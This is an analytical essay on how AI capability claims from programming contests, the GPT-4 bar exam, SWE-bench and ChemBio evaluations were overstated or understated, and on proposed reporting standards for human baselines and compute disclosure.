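No AI system received a medal in 2025. The phrase "leading systems" is too broad because only unreleased models had reached the gold score that summer. ScienceBlog also gave the wrong year for the result.

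Even the AI Index sentence, which compares 35 points in 2025 with 28 in 2024, leaves out that the earlier system needed two to three days and human translators. The seven-point difference therefore understates the improvement.

The AI Index also states that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported problems in real software, rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year. But the chapter expresses these scores as a percentage of the human baseline, and the raw scores it gives for leading models are about 77%. The Decoder (2026), a news site, reported a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent" without mentioning the baseline, so a reader would naturally think that models could solve almost every task.

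The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was more careful. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note about o3, which OpenAI had announced after the experts finished writing. The note states that o3 outperformed "many (but not all) human experts" on some tests. It leaves out the Codeforces rating, but mentions that some of the newer models had used extra computation and that there was no public information about o3's abilities in real work.

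The effects of these changes in wording are harder to document than the changes themselves. None of these passages connects a law, a purchase or a layoff with a contest rank or medal, so the idea that inflated contest figures have misled governments remains conjecture. Bengio's note comes closest to showing an influence on policy advice, since in it he tells readers to consider o3's results when reading the report's risk assessments. But he relies on several tests of programming, reasoning and science, not on a contest rating.

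### What company leaders said

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, posted a list of the company's recent results, writing that solving all 12 problems at the university finals "would have placed first in the world" (Pachocki, 2025). The words "would have" are accurate because the system was not an official entrant. He listed second place at AtCoder and gold medals at the mathematics and informatics olympiads without a similar qualification, and did not mention how much computing power any of these results took.

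Ahmed El-Kishky, who led research on OpenAI's contest systems, was more modest, calling competitions "just sort of a way to benchmark progress" in eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*. According to the article, the company did not plan to release the experimental model it had used. A customer who read only Pachocki's list could easily have expected to be able to buy a model that performed that well.

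Companies still promoted such figures in 2026, as Google did with its "staggering" rating for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Contest organisers can also add to the publicity. AtCoder's organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards after it won both finals in July 2026, according to Understanding AI.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-documented correction of an AI percentile concerns a licensing exam for lawyers, not a contest. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. It put the previous model, GPT-3.5, at 213, about the 10th percentile.

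In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the source of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile. OpenAI cited no source, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own similar exam, and the one from February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

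The February bar exam is a poor comparison because most people who take it have already failed in July. The median February score was about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's percentile among other groups.

| People counted | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
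| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For first-time takers, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and estimated its average and spread from official data. Restricting the group to those who passed uses the same formula as removing abandoned entries from a Kaggle leaderboard. If 27% of first-time takers fail, the 62nd percentile becomes the 48th, the figure in the paper's summary. The 45th percentile in the paper's table would require a failure rate of about 31%.

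Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the most accurate comparison is with first-time takers, or with those who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. The 62nd percentile, among first-time takers, is the better measure of how well it did on the exam, because leaving out everyone who failed lowers any examinee's percentile. A high exam score is in any case limited evidence of skill as a lawyer.

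The correction concerns GPT-4's percentile more than its score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200 but found problems in how the researchers had graded the essays, the other half of the exam, so the essay score of 140 is less certain. He also objected to OpenAI calling its percentiles conservative, since the 90th percentile was near the top of the plausible range.

His paper came out in March 2024, a year after OpenAI announced GPT-4 and prominent news outlets repeated the "top 10%" claim. Later researchers adopted the correction. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study that trained a smaller model for the exam, gives both the 68th and the 45th percentile and names the group for each. Live Science's headline mentions only that GPT-4 failed to pass the 70th percentile, without naming the comparison group.

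### From a contest rank to a programming job

Griffin followed the o3 results with Anthropic's figures on how many occupations use AI, and wrote that programmers were "looking over their shoulders". This assumes that a system with a high contest rank can do a programmer's job. Kukołowicz had already doubted that assumption for AlphaCode 2. He argued that contest problems are small but hard, while most work involves simple problems that are bulky because a change has to fit into a whole system and takes longer to check.

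DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model gives both a Codeforces rating and a SWE-bench Verified score for several models, which allows a rough test of the assumption.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Software problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 49.2% |
| o1-mini | 1820 | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 759 | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | 50.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest contest rating but fixed the most problems on SWE-bench. DeepSeek's test probably inflated some of the ratings, but that can't explain a gap of 1,312 points. SWE-bench scores depend on the software around each model, so small differences between them mean little. Still, anyone choosing a coding assistant by contest rating in early 2025 would have ranked these models badly.

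Skill on one problem doesn't always transfer to another, even within the same contest. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared an AI system with human contestants on three problems from the informatics olympiad. Contestants averaged between 36.84 and 38.45 points out of 100 on each problem, while the system averaged 67.04 on one and 24.88 on another. The system also scored lower on newer problems, possibly because it had seen discussions of the older ones. The best models no longer show this unevenness on olympiad problems, since two of them got full marks on three years of the contest in Vals AI's tests.

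Evidence from actual work in 2025 was mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30% faster, and one in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was helping. The slowdown measures what people achieved with the models, including the time they spent writing instructions and checking results, so it doesn't show that the models were bad at programming.

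According to the same report, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person just over two hours. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be as short as 25 minutes. These limits are already old, and the report estimates that task length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, two hours would become eight in 14 months.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure how much more people can achieve with an AI system, instead of asking only whether it can beat them. They cite research in which improving a system's standalone accuracy made the human–AI team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. Testing people and AI together is slow and expensive, so they suggest using cheap standalone tests for basic screening and reserving full trials with people for systems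 close to release. Contest results would fit well into the screening stage.

Contest ratings are a poor way to choose among models for a job, but they were a better guide to whether models were improving. Between 2024 and 2026, models got much better at both contests and fixing real software.

### Limits that lasted a few months

People have also underestimated AI by treating a flawed comparison or an early failure as a lasting limit. In his January 2025 note, for example, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

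The 2026 edition of the report soon became outdated in a similar way. It was published in February with a table of tasks that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving maths and science problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning". By the end of August, AI systems had earned full marks at the mathematical olympiad and outscored every contestant at the AtCoder finals. Ficek and colleagues reported that AI had also outscored every contestant at the informatics olympiad.

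The limit in the table was wrong within months, and may already have been wrong when the report came out. This holds even if real insight means discovering something new, rather than solving contest problems with known solutions, because mathematicians were also using AI to prove new results in 2026.

The failures of 2025, such as the 0% score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, were real, but it was a mistake to treat them as facts about AI in general when they described the models of that summer. Dębiak, who beat OpenAI's model in the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, avoided this mistake when he wrote that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". A year later, Understanding AI wrote that people had probably had their last realistic chance of beating the top models in a programming contest.

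Critics who find an error in a rating can easily overestimate how long it will matter. AlphaCode's rating was 1238 in contests from December 2021, and OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3 three years later, a rise of about 500 points a year. Ranking the candidate programs added around 300 points to o3's result, and subtracting them would set the trend back by only about seven months. The two developers used different methods, so this estimate is rough, but even a much larger correction would have been out of date by 2026.

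Critics of particular figures were often right about them, but showing that one system's rating is too high doesn't show that the next system will stay below it.

### Proposed rules for human comparisons

Better reporting would help with both kinds of error. In 2025, Wei and colleagues published a position paper with a checklist for human baselines, the human results that researchers compare with a model's. Romero and colleagues summarise the common problems that Wei's review found: small samples of whoever was available, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, recommends the checklist because it makes authors disclose how they obtained the human results and from whom.

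Papers still rarely report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the papers behind 101 tests of how well models understand images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and one of those stated how much time people had. Many of the papers may be older than the checklist, so the audit can't show whether the checklist has changed reporting.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard developed with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Under it, developers should report how many people took a test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under and how those differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge, where the concern is that a model might help someone make a weapon.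 A similar rule for contests would require a developer to print "1,162 candidates per problem" beside a rating like o3's.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on three models from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. None of the three met seven of the standard's criteria. Two of the omissions made models look weaker than they were:

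- Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. On one test, the experts had even faced a harder version of the questions.
- OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which a model picks one answer from several. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, where a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement.

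Several groups made broader proposals in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends comparing AI with a representative sample of adults and calls for unpublished tasks, independent third-party checks and a stated uncertainty for every estimate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that collects published test results in a standard format. Each card also shows what the developer did not disclose, according to EvalEval's guide for developers, *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for capability claims in any discipline. Canada's guidance for evaluators, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is part of a series with contributions from the EU, France and Singapore.

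| Proposal | What it requires | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' checklist | Who the people were and how researchers tested them | Recommended in a later survey |
| STREAM | Details of the human sample and differences from the AI test | Its developers checked three earlier reports against it |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Same instructions and tools for people and AI, independent checks, uncertainty | Google DeepMind is developing tests with academics |
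| *Evaluation Cards* | A standard record that marks missing details | Its developers applied it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks |
| ISED | A stated purpose, and the metrics, data and procedure | Government advice to evaluators |

Public commitments by AI companies to follow any of these standards are hard to find. Google DeepMind published a Codeforces rating of 3455 that it had computed itself, a month before its own researchers called for independent checks and for uncertainty to be stated.

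Evaluation Cards can show that a detail is missing without the developer's consent. Contest organisers can go further and refuse an entry that doesn't meet their conditions. Neither can reveal how much computing power a company used unless the company discloses it.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) shows that such disclosure is possible. It describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that officially took part in the 2026 mathematical olympiad. Official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold cutoff. The paper lists the points for each problem and the total computing used, 4,800 processor-hours, equivalent to more than 500 processors running throughout the two 4.5-hour sessions.
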